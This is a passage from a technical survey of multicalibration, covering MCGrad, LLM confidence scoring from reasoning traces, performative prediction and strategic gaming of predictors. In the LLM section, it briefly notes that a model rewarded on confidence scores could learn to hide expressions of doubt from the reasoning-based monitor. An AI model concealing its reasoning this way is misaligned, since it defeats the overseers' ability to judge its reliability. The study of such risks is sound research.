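MCGrad uses *gradient-boosted decision trees*, a standard method that adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. It gives the trees the model's current prediction as an extra feature. A branch can then pick out a multicalibration cell, such as people under 30 with scores between 0.6 and 0.7, and the value at the end of the branch is the correction for that cell. Each round of corrections changes the scores and therefore the cells, so MCGrad repeats the process with the new predictions. It stops when the loss on held-out data stops falling. If the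 first round increases that loss, it keeps the original model.

Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on 11 public datasets of 11,079 to 3.2 million cases, starting from logistic regression each time. To measure error, they found the score range where each group's total outcomes and total predictions differ most, divided that difference by its standard error, and reported the result for the worst group. They did this for fewer than 15 groups listed in advance, and for a large set of groups that a program generated by combining features. One baseline, from *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (Jin, Ding and colleagues, 2025), also fits trees to the current prediction, but only once and only for listed groups.

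| Method | Average reduction in error, listed groups | Average reduction in error, generated groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 54% | 56.1% |
| Jin and colleagues | 51% | 11.9% |
| Audit-and-correct | 36% | 1.4% |
| Isotonic regression | 16% | 9.6% |

Listing groups in advance works nearly as well as MCGrad if the auditor checks the same groups, but it gives little protection if the auditor checks others. The generated groups are the more relevant test of resistance to gaming.

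Tax and colleagues say that their results contradict two of Hansen and colleagues' observations, that isotonic regression is often competitive and that multicalibration can reduce accuracy. The two studies disagree less than this suggests. An error of a given size equals more standard errors in a larger dataset, about 17 times as many with 3.2 million cases as with 11,079. On the medical visits data, the smallest dataset and one that both studies used, MCGrad reduced the error by only 2.8 percent. Some of the improvement in accuracy also probably comes from adding a more flexible model to logistic regression, which is a simple starting point.

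Meta also uses MCGrad on live models, where it produces more than a million predictions per second. Tax and colleagues ran randomized trials on 27 models that Meta had already adjusted with *Platt scaling*, a recalibration method that ignores groups. The MCGrad version was significantly better for 24 models and replaced the Platt-scaled version. On a second platform, MCGrad lowered the *log loss*, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, for 88.7 percent of 120 models and cut the median model's overall calibration error by about 54 percent.

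In a later sample of 65 models, overall calibration error improved for 86 percent, but for the worst tenth it rose by at least 26 percent. Tax and colleagues examined some of the models that got worse and mostly blamed mistakes by engineers, such as drawing training and test data from different populations. The production results cover only overall performance, not errors within groups, so they are good evidence that companies can use multicalibration in production but weaker evidence that it protects subgroups.

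### How many rounds to run

Each round of MCGrad removes the errors in cells defined by the previous predictions, but multicalibration depends on the cells defined by the new ones. If a round barely changes the predictions, the two sets of cells are nearly the same and the remaining errors must be small. Haimovich, Linder and colleagues prove in *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (2026) that the smallest change in the predictions in any of the first T rounds shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, as long as the trees fit well enough in each round. The multicalibration error on the training data shrinks at the same rate.

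Haimovich and colleagues ran 20 rounds on five datasets, starting from a random forest. Training error kept falling. Held-out error fell at first, but on the smaller datasets it then rose by up to a third as the trees began to fit noise. It was lowest within two rounds on the three datasets with at most 2,000 cases, and after about six rounds on the two with more than 20,000.

Their theory suggests that the number of rounds should grow only as the cube root of the number of cases, and their bound on the error for new cases shrinks as the sixth root. Halving the bound would therefore take 64 times as much data, though they do not claim the bound is tight. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon analyze similar methods and reach a related conclusion. Feeding the prediction back as a feature avoids rounding the scores in every round, but the trees must be flexible enough to correct narrow score ranges,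 and more flexible trees need more data.

### Confidence scores for language models

Language models often give wrong answers fluently, so a separate estimate of whether an answer is correct would be useful. Here each case is a question together with the model's answer, and the outcome is whether the answer is correct. In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) proposed multicalibrating these estimates. They formed groups by clustering similar prompts, or by having a language model answer questions about each prompt, such as whether it is ambiguous or involves mathematics.

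In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) show what topic groups can miss. They collected answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model that writes out its reasoning before answering, on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro, and two sets of short-answer factual questions, TriviaQA and PopQA. For the initial confidence score, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and compared the probabilities it gave to the two words. They then corrected this score on 27 to 42 topic groups per benchmark.

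Among held-out MMLU answers on computer security, 87 had a corrected score between 70 and 80 percent. Their average score was 76.1 percent and 74.7 percent of them were correct, so the score looked well calibrated. But in 34 cases the model had treated at least two answers as plausible in its written reasoning, and only 50.0 percent of these 34 were correct, compared with 90.6 percent of the other 53. The average score was about 76 percent in both subgroups, so the errors canceled within the topic, as they did with the bank's flat score. This is a single small cell chosen as an illustration, and the 50.0 percent has a standard error of nearly 9 points, but the gap is too large to plausibly be noise.

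To find such errors across the data, Fedorova and colleagues wrote ten yes-or-no questions about the reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty, revises an earlier claim or checks a step independently. A larger model, Gemma4-31B, answered the questions from the reasoning alone, and each question defined a group. The researchers then ran a version of the audit-and-correct algorithm that always corrects the cell where doing so reduces squared error the most.

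They measured the result with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A prediction of 0.8 gives a squared difference of 0.04 if the answer is correct and 0.64 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, but calibration alone does not give a low score. For the hundred borrowers, predicting 0.5 for everyone is calibrated but gets a Brier score of 0.25. Even the true probabilities get 0.16, because the outcomes depend partly on chance.

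The table gives Brier scores on held-out answers. The first row, included for comparison, is calculated from the model's overall accuracy, which was 83 percent on MMLU, 75 percent on MMLU-Pro, 62 percent on TriviaQA and 21 percent on PopQA.

| Predictor | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy as the score for every answer | 0.139 | 0.186 | 0.236 | 0.166 |
| Initial confidence score | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
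| Recalibrated without groups | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Corrected on topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Corrected on reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Corrected on both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Adding reasoning groups to topic groups reduced the Brier score by 4.5 percent on PopQA to 15.0 percent on MMLU-Pro. On the two multiple-choice tests, the recalibrated score without groups was hardly better than giving every answer the same probability. The model's own confidence carried almost no usable information there, and nearly all the improvement came from the groups. These results differ sharply from those for the neural networks that Hansen and colleagues found hard to improve, and they fit the pattern that correction helps most when the initial score is poor.

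Average and worst-topic calibration errors were similar with and without the reasoning groups, and neither version was better on every benchmark. Correcting on reasoning groups alone also made the scores better calibrated by topic than recalibration without groups. Reasoning groups that did not use the larger model's answers, and were based only on the length of the reasoning and the frequency of phrases such as "perhaps" and "however", still improved on topic groups alone on all four benchmarks, but by a smaller margin.

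Adding groups can increase a model's error. Fedorova and colleagues give an example of three equally common cases with true probabilities of 1, 0 and 0.6 and initial scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. With one group containing the first two cases and a loose tolerance, the algorithm ends with scores of 1, 0 and 0.2 and an average squared error of 0.053. If a group containing all three cases is added, the largest available correction raises the first and third scores to 0.8. All three cases then have the same score, and their errors cancel enough that the algorithm stops, with an average squared error of 0.24.

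The corrections also depend on the population they were fitted to. Corrections were fitted to PopQA, where most answers were wrong, and then applied to MMLU, where most were right. The resulting Brier score was 0.432 with topic groups and 0.269 with topic and reasoning groups together, both worse than the initial score's 0.233. Reasoning groups transferred better, perhaps because visible doubt in the reasoning means much the same thing on any subject.

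Fedorova and colleagues also predicted which responses in BeaverTails, a safety dataset, human reviewers had labeled unsafe. The original ten questions hardly changed the Brier score. With five more questions about safety, the score fell from 0.107 to 0.102, but the calibration error in the worst topic rose from 0.068 to 0.106.

### Tests against gaming

None of these experiments included anyone trying to game the predictor. Hansen and colleagues used fixed datasets. The live models at Meta may well have affected people's behavior, but Tax and colleagues did not measure this. They also warn that MCGrad can make predictions worse after the population changes. Their test on generated groups comes closest to a hostile audit because it reports the result for the worst of many groups that nobody listed in advance, but the outcomes were fixed and nobody chose the predictor to evade the test.

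Whoever reports the results can game them somewhat by choosing the error measure. For the decision tree on the medical visits data, the algorithm of Haghtalab and colleagues reduced the worst-group error from 0.261 to 0.156 when the error was measured by sorting scores into ten intervals. With the smoothed measure, the error fell only from 0.166 to 0.155, which is within the margin of error. Hansen and colleagues found that the two measures nearly agree on datasets of more than 100,000 cases, so the choice matters most for small groups.

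Fedorova and colleagues never used the corrected scores to train the language model, and they give this as a reason why it has no incentive to disguise its reasoning. If a developer rewarded high scores, the model could learn to leave out the expressions of doubt that the reasoning groups rely on. They cite evidence that training can lead models to conceal information this way. They suggest new questions could detect unnaturally confident reasoning if some trace of the problem remains, but they did not test this.

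## Predictions that change outcomes

The guarantees for multicalibrated predictors and omnipredictors take the recorded outcomes as given. But schools, banks and hospitals act on their predictions, and those actions can change the outcomes. Researchers call this setting *performative prediction*, after the philosophical term for utterances, such as "I apologize", that carry out an act instead of describing one.

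### Warnings that look wrong afterwards

Many school districts in the United States use early-warning systems, which estimate each student's chance of graduating so that schools can help those at high risk. Kim and Perdomo (2023) point out in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* that a correct warning will look inaccurate afterwards if it leads to successful help.

Suppose a hundred students each have a 0.1 chance of graduating without tutoring and a 0.5 chance with it. The system correctly gives them 0.1, the school tutors them, and fifty graduate. Compared with the recorded outcomes, the prediction is now 0.4 too low, so the audit-and-correct algorithm would raise it to 0.5. If the school then stopped tutoring these students because they no longer looked at risk, only ten would graduate, and the prediction would be wrong again.

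*Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites experimental evidence that early-warning systems can reduce chronic absence and course failure. But school records may not show which students the warnings helped. Wisconsin ran a system from 2012 to 2023 that scored middle-school students using more than 40 features. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no guidelines for acting on the scores and did not systematically collect data on the help schools gave. If a student flagged as at risk does well, an auditor with such records can't tell whether the prediction was wrong or whether it prompted someone to help.

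Predictions can also make themselves come true, as when a bank charges higher interest rates to borrowers it considers risky and the rates push them into default. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) argues that such effects go beyond Goodhart's law because nobody has to manipulate anything. For example, a navigation system's prediction that a side road is fastest can cause a traffic jam there just because drivers believe it.

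### Forecasting, steering and stability

Kim and Perdomo distinguish *forecasting*, which aims to predict the outcome accurately, from *steering*, which aims to bring about a good one. A loss function can express either aim. For example, squared error rewards forecasting, while the loss 1 − y, where y is 1 if the student graduates, rewards steering.

The two aims can conflict. For the hundred students, the best possible forecast has an average squared error of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 without tutoring and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 with it. A district that cared only about forecast accuracy would do best to tutor nobody.

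Even if accuracy is the only aim, there are two ways to judge it. Let D(f) be the cases and outcomes that result from using predictor f, and let Risk(h, D(f)) be the average loss of h on them. A predictor f is *performatively stable* if no rival has a lower loss on the outcomes that f causes, meaning Risk(f, D(f)) ≤ Risk(h, D(f)) for every rival h. It is *performatively optimal* if no rival would have a lower loss on the outcomes that the rival itself would cause, meaning Risk(f, D(f)) ≤ Risk(h, D(h)) for every rival h.

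Suppose a bank charges higher interest when the predicted default risk p is higher, and as a result a fraction 0.2 + 0.5p of borrowers default. If the bank starts by predicting 0.2, 30 percent default. It retrains and predicts 0.3, and 35 percent default. Further retraining brings the prediction closer to 0.4, which is stable because 40 percent of borrowers default when the bank predicts 0.4.

Predicting p for everyone gives an average squared error of 0.2 + 0.1p, which is 0.24 for the stable prediction and 0.20 for a prediction of 0. The optimal prediction is therefore 0, even though a fifth of the borrowers still default. Predicting 0 leads to low interest rates, which halve the number of defaults and make repayment more predictable.

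Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that stability is easy to check because it depends only on data the predictor generates. Checking optimality requires knowing the outcomes every other predictor would have produced. Repeated retraining usually finds a stable predictor if outcomes respond smoothly to predictions, but it finds the optimal one only under much stronger assumptions.

### A probability for each decision

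Kim and Perdomo make optimality easier to reach by restricting what a prediction can affect. In their model, *outcome performativity*, each person has features x and comes from a fixed population. An institution chooses a decision d from a finite list, and the outcome is yes with probability p*(x, d). The decision can change the outcome but not the features. For example, a warning in ninth grade may affect whether a student graduates, but not the student's earlier test scores. The model leaves out people who change their features to get a better decision.

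Anyone who knew p* could find the best decision for any loss function by computing each decision's expected loss. A *performative omnipredictor* is a learned function p̃(x, d) that can replace p* in this calculation. For every loss in a family, choosing the decision that p̃ favors must lead to an average loss within ε of the best rival rule's. Unlike in ordinary omniprediction, each rule's loss is measured on the outcomes that its own decisions would produce.

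For one of the hundred students, such a predictor would store graduation probabilities of 0.1 without tutoring and 0.5 with it. A school that cares only about graduation has an expected loss of 0.9 without tutoring and 0.5 with it, so it tutors the student. If the school values the cost of tutoring at half a graduation, the losses are 0.9 and 1.0, so it does not. A user who wanted the student to drop out could use the same two probabilities, so the family can contain losses that lead to opposite decisions.

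The proof follows Gopalan and colleagues' simulated-outcomes argument for ordinary omniprediction, except that the simulated outcomes for each rule come from p̃(x, d), with d set to that rule's decision. With this change, hypothesis OI and decision OI again imply omniprediction.

The training algorithm starts with p̃ = 1/2 for every person and decision. Whenever it finds a rule whose simulated and real losses differ by ε or more, it adjusts p̃ for the decisions that the rule makes. If losses are between 0 and 1 and there are k decisions, the algorithm makes at most k/ε² corrections, which is 200 for two decisions and ε = 0.1. The final predictor has size poly(s, k)/ε², where s is the size of the circuits that compute the losses and rival rules, and poly is some polynomial. As with multicalibration, this bound does not depend on how complicated the true probabilities are.

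A careless construction would produce a far larger predictor. Some corrections depend on which decision the predictor recommends, which in turn depends on its probabilities for all k decisions. If each new version called the previous one k times, 200 corrections with two decisions could multiply the size by 2²⁰⁰. Kim and Perdomo avoid this by computing the probabilities for all the decisions at once and reusing them. This method would not shrink the predictors for oracle-access OI, whose distinguishers can also query the predictor about other people.

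Full multicalibration is harder to carry over to this model. Each cell would have to contain people who share the same predictions for every decision, and with ten score levels and five decisions there are 100,000 possible combinations. Two weaker conditions are enough for losses that depend only on the decision and the outcome. The predictor must be multiaccurate for each decision, and its errors must average out among people for whom it recommends the same decision.

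### Why training needs random decisions

To check a rule, an auditor has to know what happens to people who receive the decision the rule would make. Ordinary records may not contain this information. If a school has tutored every student with a score below 0.2, its records don't show how such students do without tutoring. The school could test each rule by putting it into practice, but every rule would then need its own trial.

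Random decisions let an auditor evaluate all the rules with one set of records. If a coin toss decides whether each student gets tutoring, about half the students receive the decision that any given rule would have made. The auditor adds up those students' losses and doubles the total. On average, this equals the total loss if the school had applied the rule to everyone.

Kim and Perdomo's bound implies that about 18,000 students are enough to estimate the losses of a million rules under a hundred loss functions, all to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence. Training takes more data, on the order of 1/ε⁴ cases, because the predictor's own recommendations change as the algorithm corrects it.

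The coin doesn't have to be fair, as long as the auditor knows the odds and every decision has some chance of being chosen. Still, the school has to withhold tutoring from some students who seem to need it. Kim and Perdomo leave open how to learn performative omnipredictors from ordinary records. Wisconsin's could hardly have been enough, since nobody systematically recorded which students got help.

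### Calibrated forecasts of a world that reacts

An institution that wants only calibrated forecasts doesn't need random decisions, even though outcomes may move away from whatever forecast it publishes. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this makes accurate economic forecasts generally impossible. Two 1954 papers, one by Herbert Simon and the other by Grunberg and Modigliani, proved that calibrated forecasts can exist anyway, but did not show how to find them. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives an efficient method for finding them that also achieves multicalibration.

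The method starts from an online algorithm that stays multicalibrated even if an adversary sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. The guarantee still holds when forecasts influence outcomes, because the adversary could have chosen any outcome that results.

1. Run the online algorithm on n people, publishing each forecast and recording the outcome that follows.
2. Keep all n versions of the predictor that the algorithm used along the way.
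3. For each new person, pick one of these versions at random and publish its forecast.

The multicalibration error, measured across the whole population, shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of people. For a hundred tests, Perdomo's bound guarantees with 95 percent confidence that the error is at most 0.1 after about 44,000 people.

Perdomo's result allows outcomes to respond to forecasts in any way, however abruptly. Earlier methods for finding stable predictors assumed a smooth response, which rules out cases such as a counselor who helps every student whose forecast is below a fixed cut-off. For most of the result's examples, though, the tests must vary continuously with the forecast, so they can't treat forecasts of 0.500 and 0.501 as unrelated.

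### A calibrated forecast with almost the largest possible error

Perdomo also constructs a world in which a multicalibrated predictor is nearly as inaccurate as any predictor can be. People have no features, so the forecaster has no reason to treat them differently. If the forecast p is at most 0.5, the outcome is yes with probability p + 0.01. If p is above 0.5, the probability is p − 0.01.

| Forecast | Frequency of yes | Average squared error |
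|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.1925 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.1925 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Every fixed forecast misses the true frequency by 0.01. Perdomo's predictor therefore publishes either 0.5 or a slightly higher number, such as 0.501, with equal probability. The outcome is yes with frequency 0.51 after the lower forecast and 0.491 after the higher one. The average forecast and average outcome are both 0.5005.

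A test that fully separated the two forecasts would find gaps of 0.01 in opposite directions. A test that varies continuously with the forecast weights them almost equally, so the gaps nearly cancel. Moving the forecasts closer together can make the remaining error arbitrarily small, so the predictor can pass every bounded continuous test.

The predictor's average squared error is about 0.25, which equals the variance of the outcomes, so its forecasts explain none of the variation. The largest possible error in this world is 0.2501, at forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51. Forecasts of 0 and 1 have an error of 0.01, because 99 percent of people then do what the forecast predicts.

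A stricter audit makes the problem worse. With a tolerance of 0.001, an auditor would reject a forecast of 0, which is off by 0.01, but accept the coin toss if its two forecasts were close enough together.

Perdomo also proves that, for yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, multicalibration implies performative stability. The proof compares the predictor with its rivals on the outcomes that the predictor brought about. In the example, those outcomes are close to fair coin tosses, so no forecast can do much better than one half. Kim and Perdomo's tests lead to optimality because they compare rules using the outcomes that each rule would produce.

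### Changing the world to fit the forecast

Passing an audit in this way is a form of gaming, even if no one intends it. Calibration is supposed to indicate that a predictor has captured something about people. In Perdomo's example, forecasts and outcomes agree because the outcomes follow the forecasts. Perdomo notes that someone who saw only the records might conclude that the predictor was very good and had no influence on the outcomes.

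A bank could do the same thing deliberately. In the example of the hundred borrowers, the flat score of 0.5 failed the audit because people with five years in work repaid with probability 0.8. Suppose the bank still scores these people at 0.5 but charges them so much interest that only half of them repay, and scores the other borrowers at 0.2, their true probability. Every score is now the true probability under the bank's terms, so no distinguisher has any advantage, even if it can query the predictor or read its code. An auditor could discover the harm only by finding out how often the same people would have repaid at a lower rate.

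Predictions may appear accurate only for the people in the records. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider predictions that affect both an app's existing users and its potential ones. In the worst case, the existing users behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite, so an audit of existing users would not reveal the errors.

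Perdomo's example is extreme, since real outcomes rarely follow a forecast to within 0.01. In the retraining bank example, the stable prediction has an error of 0.24, compared with 0.20 for the best one. Perdomo's example proves that calibration cannot rule out a very bad result, but it doesn't show how often one occurs.

### Objectives that value outcomes

One response is to stop judging predictors by accuracy alone. If yes means graduating in Perdomo's example, forecasts of 0 and 1 have the same expected squared error, and both are performatively optimal. But 1 percent of students graduate after a forecast of 0, and 99 percent graduate after a forecast of 1. The steering loss 1 − y is therefore lower on average for the forecast of 1.

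A steering loss does not measure accuracy, so a forecaster judged only on outcomes has a reason to publish whichever prediction influences people most. A performative omnipredictor reduces this problem by separating the estimates from the objective. It estimates the probability of the outcome under each decision, and the school uses its own loss function to choose a decision.

### Forecasts conditional on the action

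Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, suggest that forecasters should state what will happen under each possible action. In their simplified Covid-19 example, a government imposes social distancing if the forecast probability of many infections is above one half, and distancing always keeps infections low. A high forecast then leads to few infections and a low one to many, so no single forecast can be correct. But the forecast "many infections without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the government does.

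Predicting the outcome separately for each action works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action, and the action and the outcome have no hidden common cause. Kehrenberg and colleagues mention this remedy for lending, where it means predicting default separately for each interest rate. In the bank example, an honest forecast would have to include the repayment probability of 0.8 at the lower rate.

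Honest forecasts are hard to enforce because nobody can observe the outcome of an action that wasn't taken. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example that can be read as a choice between two treatments. Treatment A cures half of patients and treatment B cures a quarter, and a doctor picks whichever has the higher forecast. Suppose the forecaster earns more for a lower Brier score. Reporting both rates correctly gives an expected score of 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 0.2 for A and 0.25 for B, the doctor picks B and half as many patients recover, but the expected score improves to about 0.19. The forecast for B is correct, and the false forecast for A is never tested because no patient receives A.

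They prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent such misreporting in general. One alternative is to reward the forecaster according to how patients do, which gives 0.5 for honesty and 0.25 for the lie. But forecasts of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B would earn as much as honest ones, because the doctor would still choose A. Adding a small bonus for accuracy fixes this for the treatment the doctor chooses, as long as the bonus is always smaller than the difference in benefit between any two actions. With a maximum bonus of 0.2, the honest forecaster expects 0.65, the exaggerator about 0.62 and the liar about 0.41.

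Another option is to remove the reward for steering people toward predictable outcomes. The part of the expected Brier score that is due to chance is p(1 − p) for a true probability p. Lying improves the forecaster's score because this part is 0.25 for A and only about 0.19 for B. Boeken and colleagues show how to estimate this term from several patients with the same treatment and subtract it. The lie then no longer improves the score, but it doesn't worsen it either if nobody receives A. If a tenth of patients receive A at random, the false forecast adds 0.1 × (0.2 − 0.5)² = 0.009 to the expected error, so an honest forecast scores better. Random decisions are therefore useful for keeping a forecaster honest as well as for training a performative omnipredictor.

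Boeken and colleagues concede that it may be hard to justify assuming that the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. After a frightening forecast, for example, many people may stay at home whatever the government decides. Infections without a distancing policy would then be lower than if nobody had heard the forecast, and the forecaster would again have to predict how people will react.

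## People who change their features

In the examples so far, people react to a decision without changing their files, but applicants also change their files to get better scores. Students pay for exam coaching, job seekers rewrite résumés to suit screening software, and borrowers open credit lines they don't need. A multicalibrated predictor assigns a probability based on the file, so its calibration can fail when a different kind of person starts submitting the same file.

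### Gaming and improvement

Researchers call the general problem *strategic classification*. In the standard model, an institution publishes a rule, and each person then changes their features if acceptance is worth more to them than the money or effort the change takes. *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (Diana, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and Vakilian, 2024) traces this model to papers by Brückner and Scheffer in 2011 and Hardt and colleagues in 2016.

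An institution that knows these costs can allow for them. Suppose a college wants students who would score at least 60 on an exam without coaching, and every applicant is willing to pay for up to 20 points of coaching. With a cut-off of 60, the college admits everyone who would have scored 40 or more. With a cut-off of 80, it admits exactly the students it wants, but those who would have scored 60 to 79 now have to buy coaching to get places they already deserved. In 2019, Milli and colleagues named this cost to qualified people *social burden*. According to Diana and colleagues, Milli and colleagues also found that the gap in burden between groups widens as a rule becomes more resistant to gaming.

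Some of the changes people make to their features are welcome. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) separates *manipulation*, which changes a person's score but not their qualification, from *improvement*, which changes both. Cheating on an exam is manipulation and studying for it is improvement. Manipulation can also be honest, since an extra credit card is a true entry in a borrower's file but may do nothing for their ability to repay. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) defines improvement as changing a feature that causes the outcome, and gaming as changing one that is only correlated with it.

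### How gaming miscalibrates a score

After the audit-and-correct algorithm repairs the bank's flat score, the fifty borrowers with five years in work score 0.8 and the other fifty score 0.2. Both scores are right, so the predictor is multicalibrated on last year's applicants. Suppose a similar hundred people apply this year, but 30 of the low-probability borrowers respond to the rule. They might buy false letters from an employer, or find steady work that makes them as likely to repay as the others. The table shows how many would repay if everyone got a loan.

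| | Last year | 30 buy false letters | 30 truly improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers scoring 0.8 | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Repayments among them | 40 | 46 | 64 |
| Borrowers scoring 0.2 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Repayments among them | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Total repayments predicted | 50 | 68 | 68 |
| Total repayments | 50 | 50 | 68 |

When people really improve, the score stays correct. With false letters, only 57.5 percent of the people who score 0.8 repay. The bank lends to all 80 of them and expects 16 defaults, but it gets 34. If each default costs 3 and each refused repayer costs 2, as before, the bank loses 102 on this cell, compared with 92 if it had refused everyone.

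Retraining doesn't solve the problem. A new audit would lower these 80 people's score to 0.575, below the bank's cut-off of 0.6, so the bank would refuse them all, including the 50 good borrowers. False letters would then no longer get anyone a loan. If people stopped buying them, the score would be 0.225 too low for those who really had worked for five years, but the bank couldn't discover the error from repayments because it would have stopped lending to them.

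*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) points out that gaming hurts a yes-or-no classifier only when unqualified people do it, because accepting a qualified person is correct however they got there. But gaming by qualified people can still make probability scores miscalibrated. In the earlier variant with scores of 0.68 and 0.32, ten good borrowers lacked five years in work. If those ten buy letters, the top cell's repayment rate hardly changes, at 0.70, but the people left with the lower score repay at a rate of only 0.2, so that score is now 0.12 too high.

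Kim and Perdomo state that their model of outcome performativity "does not capture strategic classification". Perdomo's multicalibration result also assumes a fixed distribution of features.

No published result appears to guarantee multicalibration when people change their features in response to the predictor. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) recalibrates a model repeatedly as its predictions change the data, and proves that a chosen measure of risk stays under control, but it does not guarantee calibration within groups. Online multicalibration algorithms may provide a way to get such a guarantee, since they tolerate cases that an adversary picks. But they would calibrate scores to the features people report, so good borrowers would still get worse scores when riskier borrowers report the same features.

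### When only the mix of people changes

False letters change both how common each file is and what outcomes to expect for people who have it. Multicalibration helps if only the first changes. *Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) considers an analyst who has files and outcomes for a source population and wants the average outcome in a target population, where only files are available. The usual method estimates a *propensity score*, the probability that someone with a given file comes from the source rather than the target. The analyst uses it to reweight the source to resemble the target, and must repeat this for every new target.

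Let w(x) be how many times more common file x is in the target than in the source. If each file has the same outcome probability in both populations, then

E_target[y − p(x)] = E_source[w(x) × (y − p(x))].

Multiaccuracy keeps the right-hand side small if the audited class, which here consists of weight functions instead of groups, contains w. The predictor then gets the target's average right even though training used no data from the target. Kim and colleagues call this *universal adaptability*. They prove that the error on any target exceeds that of the propensity method by at most the tolerance α plus a term for how badly the class's weight functions fit the true shift.

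Suppose the bank opens a branch near a large employer, and 80 of its next 100 applicants have worked for five years. The weights are 1.6 for people who have worked for five years and 0.4 for the rest. The repaired scores correctly predict 68 repayments, while the flat score predicts 50. An auditor could have found the flat score's error in last year's records, where its weighted average error is 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.18.

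Kim and colleagues tested the method on two American health surveys of about 20,000 people each, which sampled demographic groups at different rates. They estimated the share of people in the second survey who died within 15 years, using only deaths from the first. The first survey's unadjusted rate was off by 10.1 percentage points, and propensity weighting was off by 2.4. A random forest was off by 1.1 points before correction and 0.5 after. In a harder test on voting, with artificially exaggerated shifts, the result depended on the functions used for correction. Simple linear functions did well, but decision trees left considerable errors when the shift did not have the shape of a tree.

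To preserve calibration within groups, and not just an average, the class must also contain each group function multiplied by each weight function, as Wu, Cui and colleagues explain in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024). *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) restates the transfer theorem and reports that multicalibrated predictors perform as well as propensity weighting and often better. Kim and Perdomo extend the idea to performative omnipredictors. The bound on the predictor's size grows with the square of the largest weight, so allowing files to become three times as common multiplies the bound by nine.

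### Which responses fit the remedy

A response to the rule is a reweighting only if the people who move to a file have the same outcome probability as those who already had it. The 30 borrowers who truly improve meet this condition, but the 30 with false letters do not. In either case the bank sees the same files, 80 with five years in work and 20 without, so it cannot tell from the files alone whether to expect 68 repayments or 50.

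Full improvement is not quite sufficient. People must move only to files that somebody had last year, because reweighting last year's cases cannot account for files that had none. The weights must also belong to the class, so the auditor has to anticipate which files people will move to. If people move toward higher scores and the mix of files at each score stays the same, the weight depends only on the score, and ordinary calibration is enough.

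Wu and colleagues try to go further by letting the audited functions depend on the outcome as well as the file, so that the class can describe changes in how files relate to outcomes. If the class contains the function that gives the ratio of new to old frequency for each combination of file and outcome, no adjustment of the scores can reduce the squared error in the new population by more than 2√α, which is 0.02 when α is 0.0001.

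But such a predictor may not exist, or may be useless. The true probabilities always pass an audit based on files, but they can fail this one. For the bank, a score based on reported employment would have to be calibrated both last year, when the two rates were 0.8 and 0.2, and this year, when they are 0.575 and 0.2. Only the flat score of 0.5 is calibrated in both years. The bank can do better only if its files contain something harder to fake, such as payment history from another lender. Wu and colleagues' algorithm did well on real data about poverty, incomes and electricity use, but nobody in those datasets was trying to fool the predictor.

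### Unequal costs

Gaming also affects groups differently when some people can afford more of it. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) gives the example of SAT coaching, which some students can get more easily than others. Suppose applicants in group A will pay for up to 20 points and those in group B for only 10. The college still wants to admit everyone who would score 60 unaided, and must use one cut-off for both groups, as the law often requires.

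| Cut-off | A admitted from | B admitted from | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 50 | 60 | Admits unqualified A students at 50–59 |
| 75 | 55 | 65 | Admits unqualified A students at 55–59, rejects qualified B students at 60–64 |
| 80 | 60 | 70 | Rejects qualified B students at 60–69 |

Every mistake favors group A. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan prove that this happens in their model whenever one group's costs are higher, even if the college knows the costs exactly.

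A multicalibrated predictor could at least detect the problem. If the cut-off is 75 and unaided scores are spread evenly, about 76 percent of the A students who report exactly 75 are qualified, compared with all of the B students who do. An auditor whose class of subgroups includes both A and B would therefore distinguish them, but a college that isn't allowed to treat the groups differently couldn't act on the result.

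Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan show that subsidizing coaching for group B can leave both groups worse off. Suppose the college refuses to reject any qualified student, so it sets the cut-off at 70. It then pays a third of group B's coaching costs, which makes those students willing to buy 15 points instead of 10. The college can now raise the cut-off to 75 without rejecting anyone qualified. A group B student who would score 65 without coaching used to buy 5 points for half the value of a place, and now buys 10 for two thirds of it. Only the college gains. Group B gets no extra places, and some group A students lose theirs while others need more coaching.

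### Fairness constraints under gaming

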